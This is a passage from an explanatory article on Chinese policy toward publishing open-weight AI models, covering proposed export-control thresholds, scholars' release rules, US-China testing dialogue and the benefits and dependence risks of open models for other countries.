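Cheung and Wang see this support as a response to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run it. Companies also have their own reasons to publish. A Zhipu product director said American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's online service, so the company had to release its models openly to enter the market at all. A US ban on Chinese models would remove that reason for publishing them.

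In July Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading too much into this, because Xi's next point was about security and control. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

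Chinese scholars have proposed several rules for which models developers may release openly. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers publish basic models after a filing, require a security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and keep technology critical to national security mostly closed. Huang Li would bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities. Chen's requirements for frontier models would apply to newer models as the frontier moved, whereas Huang's ban is tied to fixed capabilities and would cover more models as those capabilities became common.

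On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft leaves out access through apps and online services, offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, and exempts technology already in the public domain, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). 荣 gives the conditions for restricting a large model's core technology. Any one of them is enough:

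- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The ranking condition follows the frontier without amendment, because a model drops out of the top ten as better ones appear. It would also cover an efficient model that the other two conditions missed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranked in the top ten, but 荣 expects the draft not to apply to it because DeepSeek has already published it. The draft deals with some fixed capabilities separately. It would prohibit exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, however much computing the system needs.

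Much would depend on how officials apply the licensing to models not yet published. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation that closed on 15 November, so the proposal did not immediately stop releases of frontier open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply if it wanted to.

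Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make China do so, because it already monitors its internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. The threat of such attacks gives the two governments a shared interest in testing, and they set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. Hedlin argues that they would agree on standards more easily if both countries published frontier open models, because both would then be giving something up. MacCarthy would make access to the American market conditional on passing the same tests. Either approach could delay a dangerous release, but a developer in a third country could still end the delay by releasing a similar model.

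### Who gains from open models

Open models let organisations use AI without sending confidential records to its developer, and the developer can't later cut them off. Foreign customers were reminded of the risk of losing access in June, when Anthropic had to disable its two best models. Competition between companies that host open models also keeps prices low. Researchers can inspect and change the weights, which closed services rarely allow.

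These benefits matter most to people who could never train their own model. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on somebody else's model and adapt it to local languages and laws. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen, and other projects in Southeast Asia mix American and Chinese models to avoid relying on either country.

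Sharma warns that a free model can still create dependence. A country keeps the weights it has downloaded, but it needs the next version to keep up, and it may also have bought Chinese chips, cloud services and training. She compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network, which a Chinese company built with $1.5 billion of Chinese credit. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government took years to recover its bargaining power, which it did by bringing in a second Chinese supplier. Switching AI models is much easier than replacing a telephone network, as long as users keep more than one supplier and don't build everything around one company's tools.

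How much a restriction would hurt legitimate users depends on what it targets. A six-month delay on publishing the newest models would leave a university in Nairobi about six months further behind, and the university would still get each model eventually. A permanent ban on any open model that can find serious software flaws would take little away from the university at first. But as models got better at programming, the ban would come to cover nearly every model useful for writing software. The university would then fall further behind each year, while criminals could still download foreign copies.
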